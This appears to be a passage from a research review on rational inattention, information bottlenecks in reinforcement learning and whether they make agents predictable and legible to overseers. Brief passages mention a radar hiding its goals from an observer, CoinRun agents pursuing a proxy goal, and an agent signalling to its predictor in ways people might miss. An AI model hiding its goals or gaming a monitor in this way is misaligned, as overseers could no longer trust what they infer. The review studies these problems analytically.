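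Krishnamurthy points out that the test rules nothing out when there is only one decision problem, because any attention cost then passes. Even with several problems, any choices could have come from an agent that values all outcomes equally and has no attention cost. To exclude this explanation, the analyst can require the inequalities to hold by some margin. The analyst can also choose the payoffs that satisfy them by the widest margin, but this is only a convention for picking one answer, and the agent's real goals may be different.

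Krishnamurthy also extends the method to agents that decide when to stop gathering evidence, such as a detector that keeps sampling until the evidence is strong enough to raise an alarm. The monograph considers how a radar could hide its goals from an observer trying to infer them. An overseer who relies on such inferences therefore has to assume that the agent isn't acting to mislead.

### Commenters on YouTube

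Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2019), in *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior*, applied the test to about 140,000 videos from 25,000 channels, dating from 2007 to 2015. They treated all the users who engaged with a category of videos, such as gaming or news, as a single agent. The state was whether a video had more than 10,000 views one day after publication. The action was the users' response by the end of the second day, classed as one of six combinations of the number of comments (under 100, or more) and the balance of likes and dislikes (negative, neutral or positive).

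Hoiles and colleagues compared the 18 categories in pairs. Ten categories, which contained 90% of the videos, passed the test in every pairing with one another. Only two passed when the attention cost had to be mutual information. When the researchers grouped the videos by title and thumbnail instead, all four groups passed the general test, and one passed with mutual information.

The difference between passing and failing was small. On average, the category pairs that failed would have passed if the inequalities were relaxed by about 0.1% of the size of the estimated payoffs, and those that passed did so by about 0.7%. Hoiles and colleagues conclude that commenting in all 18 categories is approximately rational. But the test may be easy to pass when the analyst can choose both the payoffs and the attention costs to fit the data.

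Forecasting new behaviour is a harder test. The researchers estimated payoffs from 80% of the videos and used them to predict responses to the rest. Across 18 cases (nine categories with two states each), the forecasts were right about whether there would be many or few comments in 15, or 83%. They got the exact response, including the balance of likes and dislikes, in 5.

A much simpler rule does better on the number of comments. Predicting many comments for videos with many views, and few for the others, would have been right in 16 of the 18 cases. The target was also unusual, because it was the response that most strongly indicated the state, which is not necessarily the most common response to it.

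Some evidence suggests that the attention cost improved the forecasts. When Hoiles and colleagues left it out, all 18 categories passed, but the average squared error of the forecasts was 3.85 instead of 2.45. However, this error depends on numbering the responses from 1 to 6, which places "few comments, positive" next to "many comments, negative".

The study also concludes that users prefer to comment on popular videos, but a video with more viewers will tend to get more comments even if nobody cares how popular it is. In these data, comments grew in proportion to views raised to the power 0.88, so more popular videos got slightly fewer comments per view. The data also don't show what any viewer looked at. The study shows that a model of limited attention can describe how crowds behave, but not that the model has identified their goals or what they attended to.

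### Trained networks and language models

Trained networks are better subjects for the test because researchers can set their payoffs. *Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2025) trained a deep network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and varied the loss function, the formula that penalizes errors during training. A network with a fixed capacity would make the best use of that same capacity under every loss function. The network's predictions were inconsistent with this but satisfied both of Caplin and Dean's conditions. What it learned changed with the loss function, much as it might for a person for whom learning takes effort.

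*Modeling Machine Learning* infers this cost from the predictions and calls it a "pseudo-cost" that may not correspond to any real use of resources. Passing the test is therefore not evidence that a network has an information bottleneck.

It also doesn't show which inputs the network relies on. The test uses only the true diagnosis and the network's answer, so it can't distinguish a network that relies on the lungs from one that relies on an equally accurate shortcut.

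The model of costly learning has a practical use. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when engineers build human priorities into the loss function. For example, if doctors consider a missed case of pneumonia 99 times as bad as a false alarm, engineers can weight the training errors in the same way. In both applications studied, it was better to train the network without the weights and adjust its predictions afterwards.

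Their explanation is that the loss function affects both how a network classifies and how much it learns. Suppose that 20% of patients have pneumonia and the weights are 0.99 for a missed case and 0.01 for a false alarm. A network that diagnoses everyone with pneumonia has an average loss of 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, so learning to read X-rays could lower its loss by no more than that. With equal weights of 0.5, a network that ignored the X-rays would do best to call everyone healthy, with an average loss of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so it would have about twelve times as much to gain from learning. Weights that reflect the doctors' priorities can therefore produce a network that pays less attention to the evidence.

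The results for language models are more tentative. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) applies the test to a language model that sorts text into six levels of hate speech. The estimated payoffs are highest for answers at or near the correct level, and highest of all for recognizing the most toxic texts. But this estimate comes from only 200 answers across 36 combinations of true level and answer, so it is more of a demonstration than a measurement. The paper justifies the model of costly attention by comparing it to self-attention, the mechanism language models use to weight parts of a text. The comparison is loose, since self-attention doesn't penalize a model for the information it uses.

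Other researchers have tested whether language models have stable preferences, without considering attention costs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the results vary with the prompt, the subject and the model version, and advises against treating them as evidence of a stable utility function. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that a model's ranking of options is fairly stable but the strength of its preferences is not, and that this instability is visible only when options are nearly equal in value. The instability is a problem for inferring attention, because how carefully an inattentive agent looks depends on how much it has to gain.

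### A manager who pays to watch

The revealed-preference test assumes an observer who always knows the true state and has recorded many choices. Real overseers have limited attention too, and the agents they oversee may adapt to what the overseers look at.

Mu, Zheng and Trott (2022), in *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal*, simulated a manager and its workers. The manager's reward is the value of the workers' output minus their wages, minus a penalty of λ for each bit of information it uses about them. The workers value income and dislike work. Mu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find the manager's best policy.

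Calculating the mutual information exactly would require the probabilities of all the manager's observations and actions. Mu and colleagues instead estimated it with a classifier trained to distinguish real observation-action pairs from randomly shuffled ones. If real and shuffled pairs are equally common, the ideal classifier's odds that a pair is real are p(a,o) / (p(a)p(o)). The average logarithm of these odds over the real pairs is the mutual information. For example, if four levels of output are equally likely and each has its own wage, the odds for every real pair are 4 to 1, which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the classifier is inaccurate, the manager's penalty for using information is too large or too small.

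In the simplest version, a single worker knows how pay will depend on output before choosing how much effort to put in. As attention becomes harder for the manager, the manager makes pay depend less on output, and profit falls. The worker can end up better off, but only up to a point, because a manager who gives no attention at all does best by paying nothing. The manager also stops attending sooner if the worker chooses effort more randomly, because carefully chosen incentives then have less effect.

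Mu and colleagues also tried a different penalty, for departing from a fixed default that gives every action the same probability. As this penalty rose, the manager soon did worse than if it had paid nothing, even though paying nothing requires no information.

In a longer version, the manager employs four workers for several rounds. Each worker has one of five ability levels, which the manager can't observe. The manager sets each worker's hourly wage, and the worker then chooses how many hours to work and how much effort to put in. Output equals hours × (ability + effort), so a less able worker can look more able by trying harder. The manager sees hours and total output without penalty, but incurs separate penalties for observing each worker's output and effort. Both of these observations pass through noisy codes, as in a variational bottleneck.

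The manager pays most attention to each worker's output in the early rounds, because ability doesn't change, so early information stays useful. When this information becomes more expensive, the manager is less sure which workers are able, so wages become more equal. Average wages also rise, apparently because underpaying an able worker costs the manager more than overpaying a less able one. Profit falls and the workers' average welfare rises, though the most able workers are worse off.

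Making effort harder to observe has nearly the opposite effect. Workers try harder in the hope that the manager will mistake effort for ability and raise their wages. But they all do this to a similar extent, so they compare with one another much as before and their wages hardly change. The manager gets more output, and the workers are worse off. If individual output is also harder to observe, the effect disappears, because extra effort then does little to impress the manager.

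Mu and colleagues caution against applying these results directly to real workplaces. The simulation uses no data from real managers or workers, and its simulated workers face no penalty for the information they use. But it shows how an overseer's choice of what to monitor can change what its observations mean. When the manager stops checking effort, it measures output as accurately as before, but output becomes a worse measure of ability. The manager can still rank the workers by ability because they all increase their effort by similar amounts. If only some of them worked harder, the manager could mistake effort for ability.

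## Mazes and platform games: reading decisions from the bits an agent spends

A variational bottleneck estimates how much information an agent uses at each step, so an overseer can look at that estimate instead of inferring the agent's attention from its choices. The first experiments with this idea in reinforcement learning date from 2019 and 2020 and used small networks in simple simulated worlds.

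Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *InfoBot*, trained agents to find their way through mazes. Every episode starts with a randomly chosen goal, such as a place to reach. The agent's policy π(a|s,g) depends on the goal g and on the state s, which includes what the agent observes of the maze. Training maximises

E[r] − β I(A;G|S),

where r is the reward and β the price of information. The agent pays only for the information it uses about the goal. It can look at the maze for free.

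### When the agent pays

The charge compares the agent's policy with a default policy,

π0(a|s) = Σ_g p(g) π(a|s,g),

which averages the agent's action probabilities over all the goals it might have. An observer who knows the policy and sees the state, but doesn't know the goal, would use these probabilities as a forecast. In state s with goal g, the agent pays β KL(π(a|s,g) || π0(a|s)), so it pays when the goal makes it depart from that forecast. Averaged over states and goals, the divergence equals I(A;G|S).

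Suppose an agent starts at the bottom of a T-shaped maze, and the goal is at the end of the left or right arm. In the stem, the agent moves forward wherever the goal is, so the default is also to move forward and the divergence is zero. At the junction, an agent that always turns towards the goal goes each way half the time, so the default gives each turn a probability of ½. Once the goal is known, the turn is certain, so the divergence is log₂(1/½) = 1 bit.

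Goyal and colleagues call places like this junction "decision states". Older methods identified important places as those that many successful routes pass through, but in this maze every square meets that definition.

At the junction, the agent faces the same choice between two actions as the rationally inattentive agent described earlier. If the goal is on the left 80% of the time, a correct turn earns 1, and each nat of information used subtracts 1 from the reward, the agent always turns left and uses no information. A map of the bits it uses would be blank at the junction, even though that is the only place where it needs to know the goal. A blank square therefore shows only that the agent doesn't use the goal there.

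If the two goals are equally likely, a larger penalty on using information doesn't make the turn easier to forecast for an observer who sees the state but not the goal. The agent uses less information but acts more randomly, so the forecast is still no better than chance. The penalty helps this observer mainly where the agent could do well without the goal but would otherwise let it affect its actions.

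Averaging over every possible goal is often impractical, so Goyal and colleagues used a variational bottleneck. An encoder turns the state and the goal into a noisy code z, and a decoder chooses an action from the state and z. The penalty becomes KL(p(z|s,g) || q(z)), where q is a standard normal distribution. This penalty can overstate how much information the agent uses, because the decoder may ignore part of the code, or the code may be far from q whatever the goal is. A map based on the penalty can therefore be bright in places where the goal makes no difference.

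### Moving to larger mazes

Goyal and colleagues tested the agents in MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds. In one task, the agent starts in the middle of nine connected rooms and has to find an object in one of the outer rooms. It sees an area of 7 × 7 squares and gets a reward only when it reaches the object. The agents in the table trained in rooms of 3 × 3 squares and were then tested in larger ones.

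| Agent | Success in 5 × 5 rooms | Success in 8 × 8 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| InfoBot | 81% | 61% |
| Same network without the penalty | 44% | 24% |
| Ordinary agent that receives the goal | 56% | 36% |

The network did worse than the ordinary agent until it had to pay for information, so its design alone doesn't explain the improvement.

Another task requires the agent to cross a chain of rooms while seeing only a 3 × 3 block of squares. After training on two rooms, InfoBot solved nearly all chains of ten small rooms, while the ordinary agent solved fewer than half. In a maze based on Pac-Man, after training on a 6 × 6 grid, InfoBot reached the goal on an 11 × 11 grid 64% of the time, compared with 47% for an agent rewarded for curiosity and 5% for an ordinary one. The grid-world results may slightly overstate InfoBot's performance, because Goyal and colleagues tried five weights for the information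 penalty in each environment and reported the best.

InfoBot's behaviour was easy to describe. It followed the walls in the chains of rooms, and in the nine-room task it went straight from doorway to doorway. Someone who knew these rules could probably forecast much of its route, but Goyal and colleagues didn't measure the accuracy of such forecasts or compare them with forecasts of the ordinary agent.

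### Is the map of decision states right?

One version of the *InfoBot* paper includes a map of the Pac-Man maze in which lighter squares mark a higher divergence. Here, a summary of simulated future moves replaces the goal, and the agent should ideally use it only at decision states. The evidence is only visual, since the paper doesn't count how many light squares are junctions or how many junctions are dark. A better check would be to put the agent in each square, swap its goal and see whether its action probabilities change.

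Goyal and colleagues tested the decision states indirectly. They froze a trained encoder and used it to guide a new agent in unfamiliar mazes. The agent got a bonus for visiting places where the encoder used a lot of information about the goal, and the bonus shrank with repeated visits. In chains of five small rooms, this agent succeeded 85% of the time, while an agent whose bonus depended only on how rarely it had visited a place never succeeded.

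A 2020 paper, *IR-VIC*, by Modhe, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, revised this account. The team re-implemented InfoBot, whose code wasn't public, and trained all the agents for about ten times as many steps. They also introduced a method, IR-VIC, which needs no goals from outside. Its agent first learns a set of skills without any reward and is penalized for using information about which skill it is carrying out.

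| Source of the bonus | Five small rooms, Goyal and colleagues | Five small rooms, Modhe and colleagues | Six large rooms, Modhe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoBot's decision states | 85% | 79% | 10% |
| Visit counts alone | 0% | 99.7% | 87% |
| Encoder with random weights | Not tested | 99% | 80% |
| Corners and doorways chosen by hand | Not tested | Same as visit counts | 86% |
| IR-VIC | Not tested | 99% | 93% |

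With longer training, counting visits worked better than InfoBot's decision states. The 10% figure is doubtful, because the text of *IR-VIC* describes InfoBot as a close second in the six-room mazes. But the small-room results alone show that the original advantage depended on how long the agents trained. They also show that helping a new agent explore is a weak test of a map, since an encoder with random weights did nearly as well as the visit counts.

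Modhe and colleagues also drew maps for IR-VIC. With a penalty of 0.001 on information use, some places stood out. With a penalty of 1, the agent sometimes learned no distinct skills and the map was blank. An overseer comparing the maps of two agents therefore needs to know the penalty used for each.

Even an accurate map would show only when the goal affects the agent's action. It wouldn't show which visual feature the agent uses to recognise a junction, because InfoBot doesn't penalise the agent for using its observations. Suppose the floor happened to be blue at every junction during training. An agent that looks for blue floor and one that looks for gaps in the wall would have the same map, but repainting the floor would confuse only the agent that looks for blue.

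### A price on everything the agent sees

Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, charged for the observation itself. They used an actor-critic, which has an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. An encoder turns the state into a code z, and both the actor and the critic receive only z. Training minimises

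L = L_actor + λ_V L_critic − λ_H H + β KL(p(z|s) || q(z)).

Minimising L_actor makes the agent repeat actions that turned out better than the critic predicted. L_critic measures the critic's errors. H is the entropy of the action given the code, and this term keeps the agent trying different actions, which makes it less predictable. The last term is the penalty on information, and the λs are weights.

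A variational bottleneck adds noise, which does more harm in reinforcement learning than in image classification because an agent's actions determine its future training data. Noise can make the agent blunder and end a game before it has seen what comes next. It also makes the critic's estimates less stable. The training method reweights each recorded action by how likely the updated policy is to take it, relative to the policy that took it. This ratio fluctuates more if the two policies have different noise.

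Igl and colleagues therefore inject noise selectively. The agent plays without noise, using the average code for each state, and the critic also uses the average code. Training adds noise only in part of the actor's update. Some noise is necessary because without it the penalty would shrink the codes towards zero without limiting how much information they carry.

The agent plays without noise, so the limit on information in the noisy code doesn't apply to it, and an overseer would have to count the bits again.

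The maze in this study has one to three rooms and a new random layout in every episode, and the agent sees the whole grid. The agent with a bottleneck and selective noise solved 43% of the two-room layouts and 21% of the three-room layouts. Agents trained with standard methods against overfitting, such as dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network), solved fewer than 3% of the two-room layouts and none of the three-room layouts. Igl and colleagues tried four strengths of the penalty on information, and the weakest worked best, so the agent may not have needed much compression. These scores aren't comparable with InfoBot's success in ten rooms, because InfoBot received its position relative to the goal.

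The study's other test was CoinRun, a platform game where the agent must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Agents trained on 500 levels and then played new levels of the highest difficulty. All were trained with weight decay, which discourages large network weights, and with altered images. Adding the bottleneck with selective noise clearly raised the score on new levels, while adding dropout or batch normalisation lowered it. The paper plots these results from three training runs per method but does not list the scores.

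By itself, without weight decay or altered images, the bottleneck sped up learning, but performance on new levels fell as training continued. Igl and colleagues suggest that the agent found general features early but later overfitted.

### Changing the physics

Lu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, examined whether a bottleneck helps when the physics of a task changes. Because a large penalty on information can outweigh the reward at the start of training, they first trained without noise and then raised the penalty gradually.

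In CartPole, the agent moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Training covered pole lengths from 0.45 to 0.55 and push strengths from 7 to 13. The ordinary agent failed with unfamiliar pole lengths, whereas the agent with a bottleneck handled nearly all combinations of lengths from 0.1 to 1.7 and pushes from 1 to 40. It also scored above 195 out of 200 in six extreme settings, with poles up to 6.8 long and pushes up to 160.

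The gains were smaller in harder tasks. With a bottleneck, a simulated humanoid earned about 30% more reward on average when its mass and the damping of its joints were outside the training range. A two-legged running robot did worse outside its training range with or without a bottleneck, but the bottleneck helped when the robot's body was unusually light. In mazes, agents that had trained on three layouts learned a fourth about twice as fast with a bottleneck.

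Raising the penalty on information improved performance in new conditions up to a point, but raising it further made performance fall sharply. Lu and colleagues appear to have chosen the best penalty by looking at the test conditions, so a designer who doesn't know what changes to expect may do less well.

The paper also states that a bottleneck makes a policy more interpretable by dividing it into an encoder and a controller. But the ordinary agent in these experiments has the same two parts, with an encoder that adds no noise, so the division doesn't depend on the bottleneck.

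The other evidence is a plot of the codes for every state in a maze. Lu and colleagues made it with t-SNE, which arranges complicated data on a flat page so that similar items tend to be close together. States with similar values according to the critic lie near one another, and the plot branches according to the best action. However, the critic computes these values from the codes, so similar codes will tend to have similar values in any network of this kind. The plot doesn't include the ordinary agent's codes for comparison, and no one tested whether the plot helps people forecast actions or identify the inputs behind them. Lu and colleagues leave a rigorous study of the codes to future work.

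They also warn that the noise could occasionally produce an unusual code and a wrong action, and suggest reducing the noise after training. All these methods penalize the information used at each moment separately, although successive observations are often so similar that an agent could also use less information across time.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the standard version of CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right. It was also there in the new levels that Igl and colleagues used, so a high score doesn't show whether an agent was heading for the coin or just running right.

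Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two by moving the coin. Agents trained on standard levels still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Two later studies found the same behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents typically ignored a coin in the middle of the level. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59% of levels, barely more than 56% for a program that moved and jumped to the right at random.

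The agent's goal was hard to see from inside the network. Langosco and colleagues made a gradient map of the critic, which marked the wall at the end of the level at least as strongly as the coin. A comparison of images with and without a coin was clearer, and showed that the coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimate. The critic gave the highest value to positions beside the wall, so someone who forecast the agent's behaviour from its critic would have expected it to stop there, even if it could pass through. But when they made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it reached it.

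Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough for agents to find it anywhere.

No one appears to have tested whether an information bottleneck would help or hurt here. It may hurt, because when the coin is always at the end of the level, an agent can get the same reward by running right without tracking the coin. An agent penalized for using information then has an extra incentive to ignore the coin's position. Agents can also rely on a convenient substitute in other games. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) found that agents playing Pong can follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

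Igl and colleagues ran one experiment with competing features, using generated data rather than a game. Two patterns both revealed the correct class during training, but only one still did in the test. A network with a bottleneck relied on the lasting pattern more than networks trained with other methods did. However, that pattern was also the more general one in the training data. In CoinRun, "run right" works in every training level, so the experiment gives little reason to think that a bottleneck would favour the coin.

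A bottleneck could also make moving a few coins less effective as a remedy. Suppose an agent must choose between running right and turning back, with a reward of 1 for the correct choice. If running right is correct 98% of the time, the theory of rational inattention implies that the agent will check for the coin only if exp(1/λ) is greater than 98/2, where λ is the reward deducted per nat of information. This requires λ to be below about 0.26. At any higher value, the agent will always run right, as if no coin had ever moved. A real CoinRun agent makes many choices in each level, so the exact threshold would differ, but a designer who adds a bottleneck may need to move the coin in more than 2% of levels.

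## Driving and walking on a fraction of a bit per step

A car's position in its lane changes little from one camera image to the next, but the bottlenecks that Igl, Lu and their colleagues used penalize the agent for taking in that information again at every step. In *Robust Predictable Control*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) penalize only the information the agent couldn't have predicted. They also make the most direct claim that limiting information makes behaviour predictable. They argue that an agent trained to use few bits will prefer situations where it can easily foresee what happens next, so its behaviour will be easier to model.

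### A refund for correct predictions

Their method, RPC, trains three networks together. The encoder φ(z|s) turns the current state s into a noisy code z. The policy π(a|z) chooses an action a using only the code. The latent model m(z'|z,a) predicts the next code z' from the current code and action, before the agent looks at the next state s'. The agent's reward r becomes

r + λ (log m(z'|z,a) − log φ(z'|s')),

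where λ is the price of information. The agent pays for the code through the last term and gets a refund through the term before it, which is larger when the latent model predicted the code well. On average, the net charge is λ times KL(φ(z'|s') || m(z'|z,a)), the divergence between what the encoder reports after looking and what the latent model expected. This is the variational bound with a prediction in place of a fixed default.

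A code with mean 3 and variance 1 takes about 6.5 bits with the usual default. If the latent model predicted a mean of 2.5 and the right variance, the same code takes only 0.18 bits, and if the prediction was exactly right, it takes zero.

The designer sets a budget, such as 0.3 bits per observation, and training raises λ whenever the agent exceeds it. The budget is an average, so the agent can use no bits for nine steps and 3 bits on the tenth.

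Because the penalty per bit is part of the reward, it affects what the agent does as well as what it encodes. Suppose overtaking a car earns 2 extra units of reward and requires 5 bits about the surrounding traffic. The agent will overtake if the penalty is 0.2 per bit, but not if it is 0.5.

Eysenbach and colleagues compared RPC with other bottlenecks on six simulated tasks, two of which used images. In Walker, a two-legged robot must walk forward. With 0.3 bits per observation, RPC earned a reward of 3,562. A bottleneck on a recurrent network, which can remember earlier observations, earned 1,978. Two bottlenecks that compress each observation separately earned about 530. One of these also subtracts an information penalty from the reward, which gives the agent a reason to avoid situations that require more information, but this didn't help much until the agent could also use its predictions,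 as it does in RPC.

Eysenbach and colleagues say their method's main limitation is that agents with few bits often earn less reward on the tasks they trained on, and they doubt that anyone can remove it. They also warn that the most informative places to explore may be the hardest to compress.

### Fewer cars passed, longer strides

In one driving simulation, the agent earns reward for driving fast without hitting anyone, and it can overtake by moving into the oncoming lane. The smaller an agent's budget, the fewer cars it passed. Eysenbach and colleagues added a crash penalty of 50 because early agents crashed often, but the penalty was the same for every budget, so it doesn't explain this difference by itself.

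A second simulation kept the agent in its own lane. To encourage aggressive driving, the researchers set the reward to (x/2000)^10, where x is the distance travelled, so driving 10% further multiplied the reward by about 2.6. An agent with a budget of 0.1 bits nevertheless kept more than 30 metres behind the car in front. The agent used more bits when another car was within 15 metres, and the long gap let it avoid being that close.

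This is a better way to save information than in the 80/20 example, where the agent stopped checking for the rare state. A driver who keeps a long gap has less need to know exactly when the car in front brakes. But keeping a distance works only for hazards the agent can stay away from. A child can run into the road however long the gap is, and these simulations contained only cars.

Compression also changed how a simulated robot walked. The agent needed many more bits each time a foot touched the ground, so it took fewer, longer strides. This lets the agent track the robot's movements with fewer bits, but an unusual gait may be harder for a person to anticipate.

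### Missing observations and heavier bodies

An agent that can predict its next code should be able to act for a while without new observations. Eysenbach and colleagues tested this on Walker and on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, by randomly withholding observations. RPC filled each gap with the code its latent model predicted. They compared it with other methods, including ordinary agents that used a separately trained model to fill the gaps. None of the methods had been trained with missing observations. All performed about equally well when every observation was present, but RPC performed better than the others when many were missing.

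In other tests, an adversary nudged Ant, a four-legged robot, into the nearby state that would hurt it most. Agents that used 3 bits or more flipped over, while those that used fewer stayed upright. When the adversary instead altered the robot's observations at every step, agents that used fewer bits earned more reward.

Agents with small budgets also coped better when Ant was heavier or the ground was more slippery. The researchers made these changes much larger than in earlier studies because ordinary agents already handled smaller ones, so the advantage may matter little for everyday variation.

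### The guarantee for acting without looking

Eysenbach and colleagues also prove a guarantee. They compare the normal agent with a blind one that uses the same policy but takes every code from the latent model. The blind agent's expected total reward is lower by at most

R_max √(C/2),

where R_max is the highest total reward possible and C is the information budget for the whole run, measured in nats.

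In the proof, the two agents share a policy and a world and differ only in where their codes come from. The divergence between their possible runs is therefore the sum of the charges at each step, which is at most C. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, the probability of any event differs between the agents by at most √(C/2). If the total reward can't be negative, its expected value differs by at most R_max times that amount.

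Probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the guarantee is trivial once C reaches 2 nats, or about 2.9 bits, for the whole run. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, and a discount of 0.99 per step is equivalent to a 1% chance of the run ending at each step. Such a run lasts about 100 steps on average, so C is about 100 times the budget per step.

| Average bits per step | C in nats | Loss that the bound allows, as a share of R_max |
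|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 0.02 | 10% |
| 0.029 | 2 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 7 | 186% |
| 0.3 | 21 | 322% |
| 3 | 208 | 1,020% |

The agent can't lose more than 100% of R_max, so the bounds in the last three rows guarantee nothing. The appendix to *Robust Predictable Control* points out that, at this discount, the charge must average less than 0.02 nats per step for the bound to be useful. In the test with missing observations, the HalfCheetah agent had a budget of 0.1 bits (about 0.07 nats), more than three times that limit, and the Walker agent had 3 bits. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee their success, which is evidence only about those two robots.

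Pinsker's inequality is more useful for a forecast one step ahead. An observer who has the agent's networks and knows its current code and action can calculate the probability of each possible next action before the agent looks again. With a budget of 0.3 bits, the calculated probability differs from the one the agent will actually use by at most 32 percentage points on average. But few observers know that much about an agent.

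### Who can predict the agent?

The predictor in RPC is part of the agent. Training adjusts the encoder, policy and latent model to suit one another, and a low number of bits per step shows that they match. Eysenbach and colleagues didn't ask people to forecast what the agent would do. Their test with missing observations didn't measure forecast accuracy either, since an agent without observations can get as much reward as one with them while taking different actions.

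An agent whose own model predicts it easily can still be hard for anyone else to predict. For example, a car might look up one digit of pi for each kilometre on its odometer and change lanes only when the digit is odd. Its latent model could predict every lane change, so the agent's information penalty would be close to zero, but a passenger who didn't know the rule could only guess.

A low information penalty doesn't rule out randomness either. The penalty is zero if the latent model predicts a wide spread of codes and the encoder samples from that same distribution regardless of the observation. The resulting actions can be as random as the coin-flipper's. Reward discourages this when random movements make a robot fall, but not when several actions are equally good.

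An overseer with access to the latent model could still run it a few steps ahead to make a forecast, or raise an alarm when the real code differs sharply from the predicted one. The forecast would be a list of code values, however, so the overseer would need the policy or a simulator to turn them into movements.

Later methods replaced the agent's own model with other predictors. *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (Saanum, Éltető and colleagues, 2023) rewards an agent for sequences of actions that are easy to compress. One version uses LZ4, a file-compression program that replaces repeated stretches of data with references to earlier copies. The agent loses reward for the length that each new action adds to the compressed record of its recent actions. LZ4 has no information about the agent or its task, and it would compress the lane changes of the pi-following car no better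 than coin flips.

On eight simulated control tasks, the LZ4 agent earned at least as much reward as a standard agent, and often more. Saanum and colleagues then let it take 15 actions normally and generated the rest of the run from LZ4 alone, without further observations. In running and walking tasks, these continuations earned nearly as much reward as those from a network trained on the agent's behaviour. So a simple program could extend the agent's pattern of actions well enough to keep the robot moving, though the test measured reward and not how many actions matched the agent's own.

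The other version trains a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the agent's next action from its past ones. This agent held some joints still and switched others between two extremes. In the hopping, running and walking tasks, it earned about 75% as much reward as the LZ4 agent.

The transformer is also a less informative test of simplicity, because a better predictor's success is weaker evidence that a person could forecast the same behaviour. Saanum and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful enough transformer could learn to predict complicated behaviour. The agent can also earn the bonus through actions that signal its next moves to the transformer, and a person might not notice these signals.

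*Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues, 2023) penalizes uncertainty about what happens next in the world. A separate model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the agent's penalty grows with the squared error of this prediction. On a simulated highway, agents with this penalty slowed down and stopped overtaking, much like RPC's drivers. With the strongest penalty, average speed fell from 5.62 to 5.05, and the typical squared error roughly halved. Total reward rose slightly, from 18.9 to 20.9, because the runs lasted longer.

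On a roundabout, the same method produced agents that kept a constant high speed. The roundabout was the main source of uncertainty, so they crossed it as fast as possible. Both behaviours make the future easier to predict, but a designer who wanted cautious driving would get it only on the highway.

The model in this study is given the agent's chosen action. Jarne Ornia and colleagues note that the penalty is zero for every policy in a world without randomness, because the state and action then determine what happens next. They prove that, for a policy that never randomises, giving the model the action doesn't change the measured uncertainty. But the proof applies to an observer who knows the policy. A pedestrian guessing whether a car will brake doesn't know it, and the penalty doesn't directly make the braking easier to predict.

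Jarne Ornia and colleagues also trained RPC agents as a rough comparison and found that simpler policies left less uncertainty about the next state. This supports the claim in *Robust Predictable Control* when the observer is outside the agent, although that observer is again a trained network. None of these studies reports how accurately people forecast the agents' behaviour.

### Can people read the code?

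Without compression, the HalfCheetah agent used all 50 numbers in its code. It used 10 with a budget of 10 bits and 2 with a budget of 0.3 bits, so an overseer of the most compressed agent has only two numbers to watch.

Someone can know where to look without knowing what the numbers represent. A single number could combine the robot's tilt, speed and foot height, if the policy needs only their joint effect on the next push. As with the bird and its background, someone would have to change the tilt alone to find out whether the agent relies on it.

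An overseer could also find out what a code does by running the agent from it. Eysenbach and colleagues trained RPC to push an object with a robot arm, using codes of three numbers. They then chose a starting code and had the latent model generate the following ones without any input from the scene. One starting code was enough to complete the pushing task, and a sequence of two could push the object around a wall. Such a run would not show which observations make the agent choose a given code.

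An agent can use most of its code even under a low limit on bits. The agent in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) has a fixed limit on information instead of a penalty for using it. Its encoder produces a vector of fixed Euclidean length and adds noise of a fixed size. If the noise in each number has standard deviation σ, the code can carry at most 1/(2σ²) nats, however many numbers it contains. The agent could spread this information thinly over all of them. Rotating the code would leave the limit unchanged, so the limit itself doesn't encourage each number to stand for one thing.

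For several years, research on larger networks gave another reason to expect narrow codes to be unreadable. Anthropic (2023) described a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a toy network that had to represent 400 features with 30 neurons. If networks generally use superposition when they have too few neurons, narrowing an agent's code would make it harder to read.

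RPC's code doesn't fit that explanation well, because in the most compressed agent it had 48 numbers unused. The code could still mix features for other reasons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists several ways a neuron can respond to unrelated things even when the network has enough neurons. For example, the network may store each feature separately, but along directions that don't line up with single neurons.

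Findings from late 2026 improve the outlook. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. The exact shares depend on what counts as one job.

Cammarata also retrained an image-recognition network at sizes that differed by up to a factor of 300. Neurons in the smaller versions stood for broader categories, not mixtures of unrelated things. For example, one neuron covered many kinds of car, where a larger network had a neuron for each. If the same holds for an agent's code, a tighter bottleneck would give an overseer coarser concepts but not more confusing ones. Coarser concepts could still hide an important distinction, such as whether the car ahead is an ambulance.

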